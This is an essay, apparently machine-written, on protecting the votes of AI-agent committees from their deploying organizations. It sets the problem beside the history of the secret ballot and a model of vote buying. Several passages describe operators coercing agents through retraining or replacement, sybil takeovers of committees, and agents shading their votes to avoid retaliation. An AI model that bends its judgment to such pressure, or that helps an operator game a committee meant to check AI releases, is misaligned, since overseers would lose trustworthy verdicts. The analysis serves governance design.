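# Secret Ballots for Committees of AI Agents Under Pressure from the Organizations That Run Them

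## Committees of AI agents, and who might press them

A committee of AI agents is a group of AI agents that makes a joint decision by voting. An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task step by step with little human direction. It is now usually built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. Each member of the committee has one vote, and a rule fixed beforehand, most often simple majority, turns the votes into a verdict. The committee might decide whether a document is accurate, whether a message is harmful or whether a product complies with the law.

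The deploying organization is the company, agency or laboratory that supplies the computers an agent runs on, writes its instructions and decides when to switch it off or replace it. An economist would call this organization the agent's principal. An overseer is a party with the right to check the committee's work and no stake in the verdict, such as a regulator or an outside auditor.

The organization that deploys an agent often has a stake in the vote, which gives it a reason to pressure the agent. Human voters who depended on landlords and employers faced the same problem. One remedy was the secret ballot, especially the Australian ballot of the 1850s, which the state printed and the voter marked alone. It is much less clear that a secret ballot works for an AI agent, because its operator can copy, log and retrain it.

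### Where agents already judge together

The most common case is a panel of model judges, in which several language models grade the same piece of work and a program counts their verdicts. Researchers use such panels to score experiments too large for people to mark. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, uses one to measure detection rates. As a check, one author made 132 of the same decisions by hand, all on a single astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a reviewer with a detection that the author rejected. This is a good result, but the check was small, with only one annotator and one paper.

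Panels also screen content for safety. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, assembled six publicly downloadable models and flagged an item when at least four classified it as unsafe. When the models classified items independently, the average member flagged 36.4% of harmless items, while the panel flagged 21.6%. This reduction illustrates the usual argument for using a panel, which is that members that err on different items outvote one another's mistakes.

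A committee can also maintain a lasting resource, such as a knowledge base that many agents share. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a voting procedure for this. Agents vote to accept or reject a contested entry, or abstain, and attach a reason from a fixed list ("well-sourced", "redundant", "harmful"). A partial implementation exists, but the evidence for the design comes from a simulation of 100 agents with seven types of behavior.

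One research team ran every model in the first two panels, so nobody had much reason to press a member. Pressure becomes a concern when the members have different owners. An article by Nokia describes a hypothetical warehouse shared by robots from several companies. A robot finds an unidentified object blocking a common area, and the robots must vote on whether to store it or put it in the dumpster. GenLayer, a blockchain network that settles disputes, is a real example of divided ownership. Its documentation describes validators that run different AI models, evaluate each case independently and vote. According to a news report, *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, the network had 1,000 validators, and the system draws five at random to rule on a dispute.

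Agents from different companies communicate through shared technical standards. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five of these standards, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, and found no voting procedure in any. A committee can send ballots as ordinary messages, but the standards have no rules for reading, checking or counting them. Whoever sets up a committee therefore has to design the ballot and decide who may see it.

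### A release decision with five votes

Suppose five companies share an AI system and have agreed that nobody may release it until a committee of five AI agents approves. Each company runs one agent. All five agents receive the same test results and safety documents, each votes yes or no, and three yes votes are enough to release the system. Two of the companies have built products on the system and lose money every month its release is delayed. The other three have little to gain or lose from the decision. The agents are supposed to judge whether the evidence shows the system is safe enough, regardless of what their companies prefer.

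The committee is hypothetical, but the decision it faces is realistic. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The report doesn't mention voting agents, but it does show rival firms considering a shared check that some of them, at any given moment, would badly want to pass.

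The condition that five different companies run the five members is important. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes an attack in which one party starts several agents that look independent and uses them to take over the vote. In an example from *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026), a party with 60% of the voting weight on a three-member committee splits that weight among three identities. The committee now has five members, and the party controls three of them, so it has a majority by both weight and headcount. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, since it hides the fact that three members always vote alike. Somebody has to establish that the members are separately controlled before voting starts, and the five-company example assumes this has been done.

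### Training, instructions and consequences

A company that wants its member to vote yes can influence it in three ways, which differ in timing and in what the company has to know.

A company can train a model to be loyal to it. Training may leave the model inclined to read doubtful evidence in the company's favor, and a company that rents its model from a developer also inherits whatever leanings the developer's training produced. Any such leanings are present before a committee member reads its first safety document. Experiments are needed to measure how strong they are in current models.

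The deploying organization writes the text that the agent receives before its task, and can use it to give instructions. These can be as blunt as "vote yes" or subtler, such as "treat unresolved test failures as minor unless someone has shown harm".

Or it can attach consequences to the vote. After a no, the company can retrain the agent, replace it with another model or take its seat away. Some voting procedures have consequences of their own. In Johnson's design each agent carries a reputation score

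r = α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. A vote that matches the final decision raises α, and a vote against it raises β. If each step is 1, a newcomer with a score of 1/2 rises to 2/3 after siding with the majority once and falls to 1/3 after opposing it once. The score feeds into the weight of the agent's later votes and into whether it may review entries at all. Johnson also proposes rewards for dissenters whom later events prove right, which softens the penalty but does not remove it.

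Punishing AI agents for how they vote can change the votes cast from a committee seat in two ways. First, an agent that can plan may consider the likely reaction to its vote, much as an employee would. Second, selection can change the votes even if the agents have no foresight. If a company retrains or discards every agent that votes no and keeps every agent that votes yes, then after enough rounds the seat will be held by an agent that votes yes.

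Under either mechanism, the company has to know, or be able to guess well, how its member voted. Otherwise it cannot tell which agents to keep and which to retrain, and an agent that plans ahead has less reason to fear voting no. A secret ballot is meant to keep the company from knowing this. Princeton CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, which is about paper ballots and human voters, says that a vote that cannot be proven "cannot be sold or compelled".

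A company can train and instruct its agent without seeing the real ballot. It can rehearse the agent on invented cases until it votes as the company wants, then send it to the committee without checking on it again. Secrecy does prevent the company from confirming that the agent followed orders on the day. That loss of control might be large with a human subordinate, but it is probably small with software that follows instructions reliably.

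The three overlap somewhat. Retraining after one vote is also training before the next, so a secret ballot also deprives the company of the feedback it would use to make the agent more loyal in later votes. A company can also run a copy of its agent on the same evidence and watch how the copy votes, which no landlord could do with a tenant. This is called replay.

### Who gets to see the vote

In a national election, ballots are secret from nearly everyone. A committee can show members' votes to some parties and hide them from others, because the deploying organization, the other members and the overseer would each use that information differently.

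Members should not see one another's votes too early, because they copy. Hu and Qu tested a similar situation by showing each model six lines of text from six supposed peers before a second round of judging. The panel raised false alarms on 43% of harmless items when the peers abstained, and on every harmless item in all six datasets when the peers all asserted the wrong label. Because the peers were only lines in a prompt, the experiment measures the influence of a shared false opinion and is only indirect evidence about early votes. In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes until voting closed improved the accuracy of accepted entries by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, more than any other single part of the design.

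The usual method is a commit-reveal scheme, which *TRUST* (2026) proposes for auditors of AI services. Each auditor joins its vote, pass or fail, to a random number and computes a hash of the pair, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the vote. It publishes the fingerprint first, then the vote and the random number after the deadline. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the vote has not changed. GenLayer's validators likewise submit encrypted votes first and reveal them later. This prevents copying but not retaliation, because every vote eventually becomes public. In the release example, the two impatient companies would know by evening whether their members had voted no.

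Secrecy from the deploying organization therefore has to last. Retraining can come a month after the vote as easily as an hour after it.

Unlike the companies, the overseer has no use for a particular verdict, but it has good reason to look at the votes, to confirm that each member voted once, that the count is right, and that no member has broken down. Johnson notes that publishing votes allows an audit but invites retaliation, while keeping them private protects independence but somewhat reduces accountability. Giving the overseer more information than the companies get eases this conflict but creates records that might leak. In practice, designers tend to favor disclosure. For example, the panel design in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Loganathan, 2025) keeps its models' intermediate outputs so that people can trace a decision afterwards,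 which also lets anyone who holds the archive read what each model concluded.

No published account, as of December 2026, describes a working committee of AI agents whose ballot stays hidden from the organizations that run the members. Two papers use terms that suggest such secrecy, but their procedures hide information only from the other agents. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), an experiment with groups of models, "anonymous voting" means that the answers carry labels such as "agent1" instead of model names, and "hidden tally" means that a model cannot see earlier votes before casting its own. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) uses "blinded voting", which hides who wrote each proposal. Kang and Diponegoro sketch a compliance decision by five agents, very close to the release example, in which ballots stay sealed until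 all members have voted, but a permanent record names the dissenting agent and gives the strength of its objection.

The nearest thing to a real case is the prototype in *Conclave*, which the developer Kotra built on a test network of the Ethereum blockchain. Agents score a piece of work from 0 to 100 and encrypt their scores. The system adds up the encrypted scores and decrypts only the average. One reason Kotra gives for the design is retaliation, since an agent may hold back an honest low score if the organizer of the round can see it. But the program that runs each agent receives the plain score from the language model before encrypting it. The agent's account can read that score later, and so can anyone who operates the agent. Kotra's setup instructions put the keys of all three agents in a single settings file.

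Other designs use encryption but have no AI members. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) hides the individual scores of a committee that certifies documents for use by language models, but the committee consists of human experts. Aragon, which makes voting software for online organizations, advertises ballots that even the organization administering the vote cannot read. But if an AI agent cast such a ballot, the organization deploying the agent would still own the machine on which it chose its vote. Standard definitions of ballot secrecy do not cover this situation. In the test from *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), Alice and Bob swap votes between two imagined elections, and the ballot counts as secret if an attacker who sees all the public election data can do no better than guess which election took place, but a deploying organization sees far more than the public data.

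### Assessors and delegates

The argument for hiding votes from the deploying organization holds only for some committees, because agents can vote as assessors or as delegates. An assessor votes according to its own judgment of the evidence, as the five members in the release example do. A delegate votes according to the wishes of whoever sent it, as a personal assistant does when it votes on a meeting time for its user.

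Nokia's article makes a similar distinction between agents that vote on their own and agents that vote on behalf of humans, but it draws the line in a slightly different place. It lists semi-autonomous trucks choosing a common speed among the agents that vote on their own, each with "preferences" that depend on fuel costs, wear and the urgency of the delivery. The test used here is what the vote is supposed to track. Since the costs and the delivery are the owner's, the truck is a delegate, however independently it calculates.

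Hiding a delegate's vote from the party it represents defeats the purpose of having a delegate, which is to get that party's wishes counted. If the party cannot see the vote, it cannot tell whether the delegate followed its wishes, misunderstood them or took a bribe to ignore them, and it has no basis for correcting or replacing the delegate. For example, holders of the cryptocurrency Cardano can assign their voting power to representatives, whose votes are public. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* proposes hiding those votes while voting is open, so that representatives cannot react to one another, and then publishing them with the reasons, so that holders can judge how their representatives did. A delegate can still do its job if its vote is hidden temporarily from other voters, or permanently from outsiders who might offer bribes or make threats. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder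 of Ethereum, has suggested secrecy from such outsiders for personal voting agents, in remarks carried by MEXC.

AI delegates may turn out to be the more common kind. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* mentions reports that JPMorgan is replacing its human advisers on shareholder votes with an AI system, covering $7 trillion of clients' assets. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes work by Capponi and colleagues, who had agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight online organizations and measured how often they matched the human outcome. Agreement with people is a reasonable way to score a delegate, but an assessor can agree with everyone and still be wrong.

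A company with money at stake has an obvious interest in blurring the distinction. In the release example, the company could say that the member is its agent, running on its computers, and that it is entitled to know what the member did in its name. The committee's founding rules must preempt that claim by stating that each company holds its seat to supply a judgment, not to vote for its own interests.

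Even then, the company can fairly complain that, without seeing its member's votes, it would struggle to notice if the member started voting at random. Johnson points out that under rules such as the European Union's AI Act, the deployer is responsible for its system's behavior, however autonomous the system is. Johnson's own design notifies the operator of a misbehaving agent so that the operator can pause and repair it. With secret ballots, someone else would have to watch for random voting, and the overseer is the only candidate without a stake in the result.

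## How elections became secret and what that changed

For much of the nineteenth century, a British voter said in public whom he was voting for, and a clerk wrote the choice beside his name. Clerks also kept a public running count, so late voters knew which candidates still had a chance, as a correspondent of the Journal of Liberal History (2019) explains. A landlord could find out how his tenants had voted by sending someone to listen.

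Many tenants rented their farms one year at a time. In 1841 the politician Lord Stanley said that people forecast a county election by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) quotes this remark in an economic study of how employers turn control over jobs into control over votes. A tenant voting within earshot of the landlord's agent is the closest human parallel to an AI agent voting on a machine that its deploying organization can read. In both cases, someone with a stake in the vote can also remove the voter.

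### An eviction in Cardiganshire

Before the general election of 1868, a Welsh tenant named Rees Jones received a letter from his landlord's estate manager, W. Cottrell, accusing him of canvassing for the Liberal candidate. The landlord expected Jones to vote for the Conservative, the landlord's cousin, and Cottrell warned that Jones and any other tenant who refused would have to leave. Jones voted Liberal and received notice to quit. He could have his holding back if he paid £10 a year more and guaranteed in writing that he would vote with his landlord in future. The guarantee was useful to the landlord only because he could check how Jones voted at the next election.

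Henry Richard, a Liberal member of Parliament, read the letter to the House of Commons in 1869. It appears in Hansard, the official record of debates, under *Elections (Wales) Resolution*. Richard counted 43 tenants in Cardiganshire and 26 in Carmarthenshire who, he said, had received notice to leave only because of how they had voted.

A count of evictions leaves out the tenants who gave in to their landlords. Richard also described six tenants who asked their landlord, C. R. Longcroft, for permission to vote according to their consciences. Longcroft wrote back of the "good understanding" between them and said he expected their votes, but made no explicit threat. Five then voted Conservative, and the sixth voted Liberal and received notice to quit.

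Historians have since questioned how common political evictions were. A journalist toured the two counties in the winter of 1869–70 and published 41 reports of evictions, and a Conservative newspaper invited the accused landlords to reply. In *The Anatomy of an Eviction Campaign*, Cragoe (1998) compared the two sides' accounts and analyzed the 35 cases in which the landlord gave a reason. Twelve landlords blamed bad farming, eight said the tenant had already arranged to leave, and ten gave other nonpolitical reasons, such as a broken lease. Only five evictions clearly arose from the election. Richard had told the Commons about Caleb Morris, a father of ten who died, supposedly of disappointment, after losing his farm. According to the landlord, Morris had said he was selling up to move to America.

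Neither side was a neutral witness, since the landlords were answering a public accusation and the tenants could hope for money from a compensation fund. Cragoe also concedes that some landlords may have acted on faults they would have overlooked in a tenant who voted their way. That kind of punishment is hard to detect, and an AI company could do the same by replacing an agent for "poor performance" a month after an unwelcome vote.

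In most of the cases that Cragoe accepts as political, the landlord objected to open campaigning or defiance, and several of these landlords kept other tenants who had voted Liberal. Cottrell's letter is harder to explain this way, because it extended the threat to every tenant who refused. But Jones had also canvassed, and a secret ballot would have hidden his vote but not his canvassing. An AI agent that argues for a no vote during a committee's discussion is similarly exposed, even if the committee's ballots are secret.

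The landlords didn't always get the result they wanted. The Liberal won Cardiganshire by 2,074 votes to 1,918, according to UK Parliament's *UK general election results 1832–2019*.

In the United States, factory owners and railroads applied the same pressure. *Vote for your Bread and Butter* (Cohn-Postar, 2021) describes employers who threatened layoffs if the wrong party won and watched their workers at the polls. The official digest of disputed congressional elections for 1865–71 mentions such intimidation four times, and the digest for 1876–80 contains dozens of examples. Part of the rise may have come from people being more willing to complain, but a depression that began in 1873 had also made jobs scarcer and threats of layoffs more frightening.

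American voters used paper ballots, but these gave them little privacy. Lepore recounts in *How we used to vote* that in 1859 no election official anywhere in the country supplied ballots. Voters got a printed ticket from a party worker or cut one out of a newspaper, then pushed through the crowd to hand it in at a window. Parties could make their tickets recognizable at a distance by printing them on colored paper.

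Votes were easy to buy when ballots were not secret. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Vote That Failed* describes the "floaters" of the 1880s, who voted for whichever party paid more. In 1888 the Republican official William Dudley advised party workers in Indiana to divide the floaters into groups of five, each under a trusted man who would make sure all five voted the way they had been paid to.

### The parts of the Australian ballot

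Tasmania, Victoria and South Australia passed secret ballot laws within two months of one another in early 1856. Athens and Rome had used secret voting long before, and France had written it into its constitution in 1795. The Australian colonies combined several precautions, each against a different kind of pressure, into one procedure.

The government printed the ballot and put every candidate's name on it. All the ballots looked alike, so nobody could tell a person's choice from the color or thickness of the paper. Official printing also ended the parties' control over the supply of ballots. A landlord's agent could no longer hand a tenant one party's ballot and make sure the tenant never got another.

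The voter's own marks could still identify the ballot. In Victoria, voters crossed out the names of the candidates they did not want. South Australia soon switched to a cross in a box beside the chosen name, as the Museum of Australian Democracy's *What is the secret ballot?* recounts. A cross leaves less room for variation than a line through several names, so it is harder for a voter to make a ballot recognizable with a prearranged mark.

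The voter marked the ballot in a private compartment at the polling place, where no agent or employer could watch. Without the compartment, an official ballot would have protected nobody, because an agent could have stood beside the voter and seen how they voted.

The voter then folded the paper and dropped it into a locked box in front of the polling officers, who could see that the voter cast only one ballot but not what was marked on it. The ballots mixed inside the box, which broke the link between each paper and the person who had cast it. Mixing works better with more ballots, so it hides each voter well among a thousand but may not among five.

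Witnesses chosen by the candidates watched officials open the box and count the ballots. This last precaution dealt with a problem that secrecy had created, rather than with landlords' power over tenants. Under open voting, anyone could add up the clerk's list, and voters could check that it showed their choices correctly. Once ballots were anonymous, a dishonest official could swap or miscount them, and no voter could point to the one that was wrong. Having witnesses at the count partly made up for the loss of that easy check.

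At Victoria's first secret election, officials announced the results at the end instead of every hour. Hourly totals would have weakened the secrecy that came from mixing the ballots together, because an observer who knew which few people had voted in the past hour could have compared the last two totals and narrowed down their choices.

### Why voters could not be allowed to opt out

If secret voting is a right but not a requirement, a landlord can ask his tenants to give it up. Tenants who intend to vote as he wants lose nothing by showing him their ballots, so they do. Soon only those who intend to disobey him still vote in private, and using the booth reveals their intention. When the law requires everyone to use the booth, using it no longer raises suspicion, and tenants can't show the landlord their ballots. Voters who want to sell their votes also can't prove to the buyer how they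 voted.

Compulsory secrecy prevents voters from showing how they voted, which some may be proud to do. West Virginia's constitution still lets people choose between an open ballot and a secret one. That choice is weak protection for anyone whose employer would notice which kind of ballot they used.

On a committee of AI agents, a company should therefore not be able to instruct its agent to publish how it voted. An agent that reliably follows instructions would comply, and the other companies would then have reason to wonder why their own agents had not done the same.

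### The spread to Britain and the United States

Britain adopted the secret ballot in the Ballot Act of July 1872, and voters in the Yorkshire town of Pontefract first used it at a by-election four weeks later. The act ended spoken voting and the public platform, but each ballot carried a number that officials could in principle use to identify the voter. About 16% of those who voted at Pontefract were illiterate and could not mark a printed ballot unaided, so officials had to make special arrangements to record their votes.

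In Ireland the act allowed tenants to vote against their landlords, and the election of 1880 is usually taken as the end of the landlords' power over parliamentary seats. The act's effect on bribery in Britain is harder to judge, because Parliament passed a law against corrupt election practices in 1883, and many people give that law most of the credit for the decline.

Louisville, Kentucky, was the first American city to adopt the Australian ballot, and in 1888 Massachusetts became the first state to adopt it statewide. By 1896, Cohn-Postar notes, 92% of Americans voted in secret, and the states that still did not use the secret ballot were all in the South. South Carolina did not switch to government-printed ballots until 1950. Many early state laws omitted parts of the Australian procedure, so the protection offered by a "secret ballot" might have differed considerably between states.

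Today about 60% of countries use the Australian ballot, according to an imperfect database cited in *The secret ballot with an antipodean twist* (Brent, 2019). Another 20% use the French ballot, in which each candidate or party has a separate paper and the voter seals one of them in an envelope.

### Chile: were the voters loyal or afraid?

Some historians of England argue that tenants voted with their landlords willingly, out of loyalty or in the hope of favors. Open voting records cannot show whether this is true, because a loyal tenant and a frightened one vote the same way. A secret ballot can distinguish the two, since only the frightened tenant has a reason to change his vote.

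Baland and Robinson ran this test on Chile, where each party issued its own ballot papers until May 1958, when the government introduced a single official ballot covering every party. Before then, a voter had to ask for the Socialist ballot to vote Socialist, and anyone nearby could hear the request. The study focuses on the *inquilinos*, farm workers who lived on a landlord's estate under long and often hereditary arrangements, and who lost their homes if they lost their jobs.

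The study compares the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, lost 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and 16.2 points in those with fewer. The difference, 14.1 points, is a rough estimate of the votes that landlords had controlled.

A regression makes the comparison more precise. In simplified form it is

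R = a + t + b·I + d·I·S,

where R is the right-wing share of the vote in a municipality, a is a constant for that municipality, t is the change common to all of them between the two elections, and I is the number of inquilinos relative to the number of voters. S is 0 in 1957 and 1 in 1965. If landlords controlled the inquilinos' votes before the reform, b should be positive. If the secret ballot then freed the inquilinos completely, d should be negative and should cancel b, so that b + d = 0.

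The estimates fit this prediction. In 1957, a municipality whose ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) gave the right about 6 percentage points more of the vote. In 1965 the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other farm workers had not favored the right in the same way in 1957, so the pattern was not simply rural conservatism. When Baland and Robinson included both the share of land in large farms and the share of inquilinos in the farm workforce, only the share of inquilinos still predicted the vote, so dependence on one employer was a better predictor than the presence of big landowners.

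This evidence calls for caution because the Chilean right was losing support everywhere in the 1960s and the electorate grew quickly between the two elections. No records show how many inquilinos were registered to vote, so Baland and Robinson tried several assumptions. The main coefficients kept the expected sign under all of them but sometimes lost statistical significance, especially when the regression allowed each province its own trend. The effect was also smaller and less certain in 1961, three years after the reform, than in 1965. Still, loyalty alone does not easily explain why the right lost so much more ground where inquilinos were numerous.

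Landowners had a lot to lose. In a later version of the study, Baland and Robinson estimate that political control over workers made up 25% of the value of Chilean land before the reform.

A secret ballot would not change the vote of an AI agent that its company has trained to favor a yes, any more than it would change the vote of a tenant loyal to his landlord.

### Germany: secrecy without a booth

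In imperial Germany the ballot was secret by law, but until 1903 voters were given neither an envelope for it nor a private place to prepare it. The parties printed the ballots and their agents handed them out. Baland and Robinson quote a historian of the period who found that a poor man often had no physical way to vote for anyone but the local squire's choice. In France, until 1913, ballots differed slightly in size, color or thickness, and election officials who noticed the difference could tell the voter's landlord or employer.

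Isabela Mares's *From Open Secrets to Secret Voting* (2015) studies German employers through the complaints that voters and losing candidates filed about elections to the national parliament, the Reichstag. Complaints of intimidation were more common in districts where a few large employers dominated the labor market. Workers there had few other places to work if they were fired, and the employers could easily coordinate. Workers in the most frightened districts may have filed no complaints, in which case the true link between employer concentration and intimidation would be stronger than the complaints suggest.

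An AI agent is an extreme case of this dependence. It has one operator and no outside option.

### New York: paying people to stay home

Voter turnout in the northern United States fell around 1900, and one proposed explanation was that the secret ballot had ended rural vote-buying. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, tested this explanation in New York, using turnout figures from 1870 to 1916 and a systematic reading of election stories in newspapers of the time. They concluded that neither corruption nor a change in voters' habits alone explained the decline.

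According to the newspapers, party workers bought votes before the reform, and after it they paid people likely to vote for the other side to stay home. They changed methods because they could no longer see which candidate a bribed voter had chosen, but could still see whether he had come to the polling place. Newspaper stories are uneven evidence, because many papers of the period supported a party and reported the other side's bribery more eagerly than their own side's. They do show that the secret ballot left turnout visible and that parties used this.

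A committee that lets its members abstain, or fail to respond, has the same weakness if the companies can see who took part. A company that cannot see how its agent voted can still tell it not to vote. The five-company release decision needs three yes votes, so an abstention counts against release and helps only a company that wants delay. If the rule were a majority of the votes cast, either side could gain by keeping a member from voting.

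Kuo and Teorell's *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes* (2017) studied disputed congressional elections and found that the Australian ballot reduced vote buying and intimidation, but that cheating shifted toward voter registration and the handling of ballots. Once parties could no longer control how people voted, they had more to gain from controlling who could vote and who counted the ballots.

None of these studies is a controlled experiment, because governments chose when to reform. Aidt and Jensen (2012), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, education and urban growth were already making votes too expensive to buy, and that countries switched for this reason. If so, some of the decline in corruption after a reform would have happened anyway. This objection applies less to the Chilean study than to a simple before-and-after comparison, because the study compares places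 that went through the same reform but had different numbers of dependent workers.

### Ways around the booth

Chain voting lets a vote buyer defeat even a well-run Australian ballot with one stolen official ballot paper. The buyer marks the stolen blank and gives it to a voter outside the polling place. The voter goes in, receives another blank ballot, puts the premarked one in the box and brings the blank one out. The buyer pays for it, marks it and gives it to the next voter. Each blank ballot brought out is good evidence that the voter cast the premarked one, even though nobody watched them vote.

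Officials can prevent chain voting by printing a number on a removable stub on each ballot. They record the number when they hand the ballot to the voter, check that the voter returns the same one, and tear off the stub before the ballot goes into the box. The voter then cannot substitute a ballot from outside, and the ballot in the box has no number on it.

A voter with a phone can give a vote buyer simpler evidence by photographing the marked ballot, which is one reason Singapore forbids voters to use electronic devices in polling stations. The voting booth was designed to keep other people from looking in, not to stop voters from carrying evidence out. Software can copy its own records far more easily than a person can photograph a ballot.

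Postal voting removes the voting booth. Colorado, Oregon and Washington conduct their elections by mail, so no official can tell whether a voter filled in the ballot alone or with a spouse or employer looking on. These states have accepted weaker secrecy to make voting more convenient. An AI agent that votes from its company's servers is in much the same position as a worker who fills in a postal ballot in front of the boss.

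Secrecy can also fail because voters don't believe in it. *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports a field experiment before the 2010 American elections in which letters explaining the protections for secrecy raised turnout among registered voters with no record of having voted.

*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* found that letters about ballot secrecy had no apparent effect on people who had voted before. A frightened voter who doubts that the ballot is secret will act as though it were public, and an AI agent that weighs the consequences of its vote might do the same.

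### Mill's case for voting in public

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of the secret ballot, also disapproved of landlords who coerced voters. He argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a vote is a trust because it gives the voter power over other people. The voter must therefore use it for the public good and has no more right to please himself with it than a juror has with a verdict. Mill thought people perform such duties better when others can see and criticize them, and he feared that secrecy would lead voters to think the vote was theirs to use for their own benefit.

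Mill accepted that secrecy was right where coercion was the greater danger. He thought this had been true of Britain thirty years earlier, but that by 1861 the voter's own selfishness had become the larger problem. Coercion had not ended, however, and Rees Jones received his eviction notice a few years later.

Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the argument in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). In a large election, one vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little practical reason to think hard about their choice and can indulge a whim or a prejudice. If their votes were public, they would want to be able to defend them to people whose good opinion they valued. That would push them toward choices they could justify by the common good.

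One reply is that public votes can be bought. In the discussion under Crooked Timber's *Secret Ballots* (2006), Peter Levine complained that the debate was ignoring the need for secrecy to prevent a market in votes. Another participant objected to Mill's standard that a citizen should vote as if "he were the sole voter". Taken literally, it would oblige people to write in whoever they thought best suited to govern, even if that person was not a candidate and could not win.

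The philosopher Annabelle Lever argued in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007) that secrecy would be justified even without bribes or threats, because citizens are entitled to take part as equals without having to answer to their neighbors. This is a good defense of secrecy for human citizens, but it hardly applies to an AI assessor, which has a seat only because someone wants its judgment.

Laboratory experiments give Mill some support. In *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior* (2019), Rebecca Morton and Kai Ou had participants vote on options that set their own gain against the good of others, and found that people voted more generously when the votes were public. But participants in a laboratory can't evict each other, as a landlord could evict a tenant over a vote. The result suggests that people behave better in front of observers who approve of generosity, but it doesn't show how they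 would vote in front of an observer who stands to profit from one answer.

Mill's argument applies especially strongly to assessors, because their votes are a trust in exactly his sense. In the release example, though, publishing the votes would also show them to the two impatient companies, and Mill's exception covers that case. The overseer would have to provide the scrutiny he wanted instead.

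## Why a vote that cannot be proved is hard to buy or punish

Under a secret ballot, Rees Jones could have signed the guarantee his landlord demanded, taken back his farm and voted Liberal again.

A vote is unverifiable when no outsider can confirm how the voter cast it, even with the voter's help. Anyone who wants to buy or punish such a vote must rely on what they can still see, usually the committee's decision. How much this protects the voter depends on how often a single vote changes the decision.

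### The price of one vote

Suppose a committee member concludes that the evidence calls for a no vote, but the organization that deployed it wants a yes. Let R be the reward for voting yes, which can include escaping a punishment such as retraining. Let c be the largest reward the member would refuse in order to vote no. For an AI agent, c need not correspond to anything the agent feels.

If the organization sees the vote, the member complies when

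R > c.

If the organization sees only the decision, it can promise R only on condition that the whole committee says yes. The member's own vote then affects its reward only when that vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. In every other case the member gets the same reward whichever way it votes. If p is the chance that its vote is pivotal, it complies when

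pR > c, or R > c/p.

In a five-member majority vote, a member is pivotal when the other four split two against two. If each of them independently votes yes with probability q, the chance of this is

p = 6q²(1 − q)².

In a committee of fifteen, the other fourteen have to split seven against seven.

| Members | Chance that each other member votes yes | Chance of being pivotal (p) | Reward needed if votes are secret |
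|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | about 2.7c |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.154 | about 6.5c |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.209 | about 4.8c |

With visible votes, the reward needed is just above c in every row. With secret votes, it is highest in the second row because voting yes raises a member's chance of collecting the reward only from about 82% to 97%. The others usually approve the release without that member's vote. Secrecy therefore protects least when a committee is evenly divided, which is also when one bought vote is most likely to change the decision.

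On average, the payer spends less than these prices, because it pays only when the committee votes yes. In the first row, the committee votes yes 69% of the time if the member complies, so the average payment is about 1.8c.

The member also has to believe that its vote is secret. Suppose it thinks there is a chance s that the organization can see the vote after all, and will then pay according to the vote. It complies when

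(s + (1 − s)p)R > c.

With p at 0.375 and s at one half, the price falls from 2.7c to about 1.5c. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that politicians benefit from this kind of doubt, because an offer to buy a vote makes voters less sure that the ballot is secret. A company could try to create the same doubt by writing in its agent's instructions that the company will know how the agent voted.

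So far we have assumed that the member minds casting the wrong vote. It might instead mind the wrong decision, and suffer a loss L if the committee approves an unsafe system, however it voted itself. With visible votes, such a member complies when R exceeds pL, because its yes changes the decision only with probability p. With secret votes, it complies when pR exceeds pL, so the price is L. Secrecy again multiplies the price by 1/p, but from a much lower starting price, pL, which a payer who can see the votes can push almost to zero.

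### Paying only for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) illustrates vote buying with three neighbors who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. Each neighbor would lose L from the sale, and two yes votes are enough to approve it. The developer offers each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus L if that vote is pivotal.

If the other two vote the same way as each other, a neighbor cannot change the result and gains a penny by voting yes. If the other two split, the neighbor loses L by voting yes, but the developer repays L plus a penny. Each neighbor does better by voting yes in both cases, so all three vote yes. No vote is then pivotal, so the developer owes only three pennies, and the neighbors together lose 3L.

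Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbors, because each still does better by voting yes, whatever the others promise. The scheme also works in larger committees and under any voting rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer would have to compensate everyone.

These offers work only if the payer can see who voted yes and whether the others were split, and if the members trust it to pay. A payer who sees only the decision has to compensate a bare majority in full, which costs 2L with three neighbors and 3L in a committee of five. *Corruption, Competition, and Contracts* (Vardy and Morgan 2006) similarly finds that when rival interest groups compete for votes, the votes become extremely cheap or even free if payments can depend on both a member's own vote and the vote shares.

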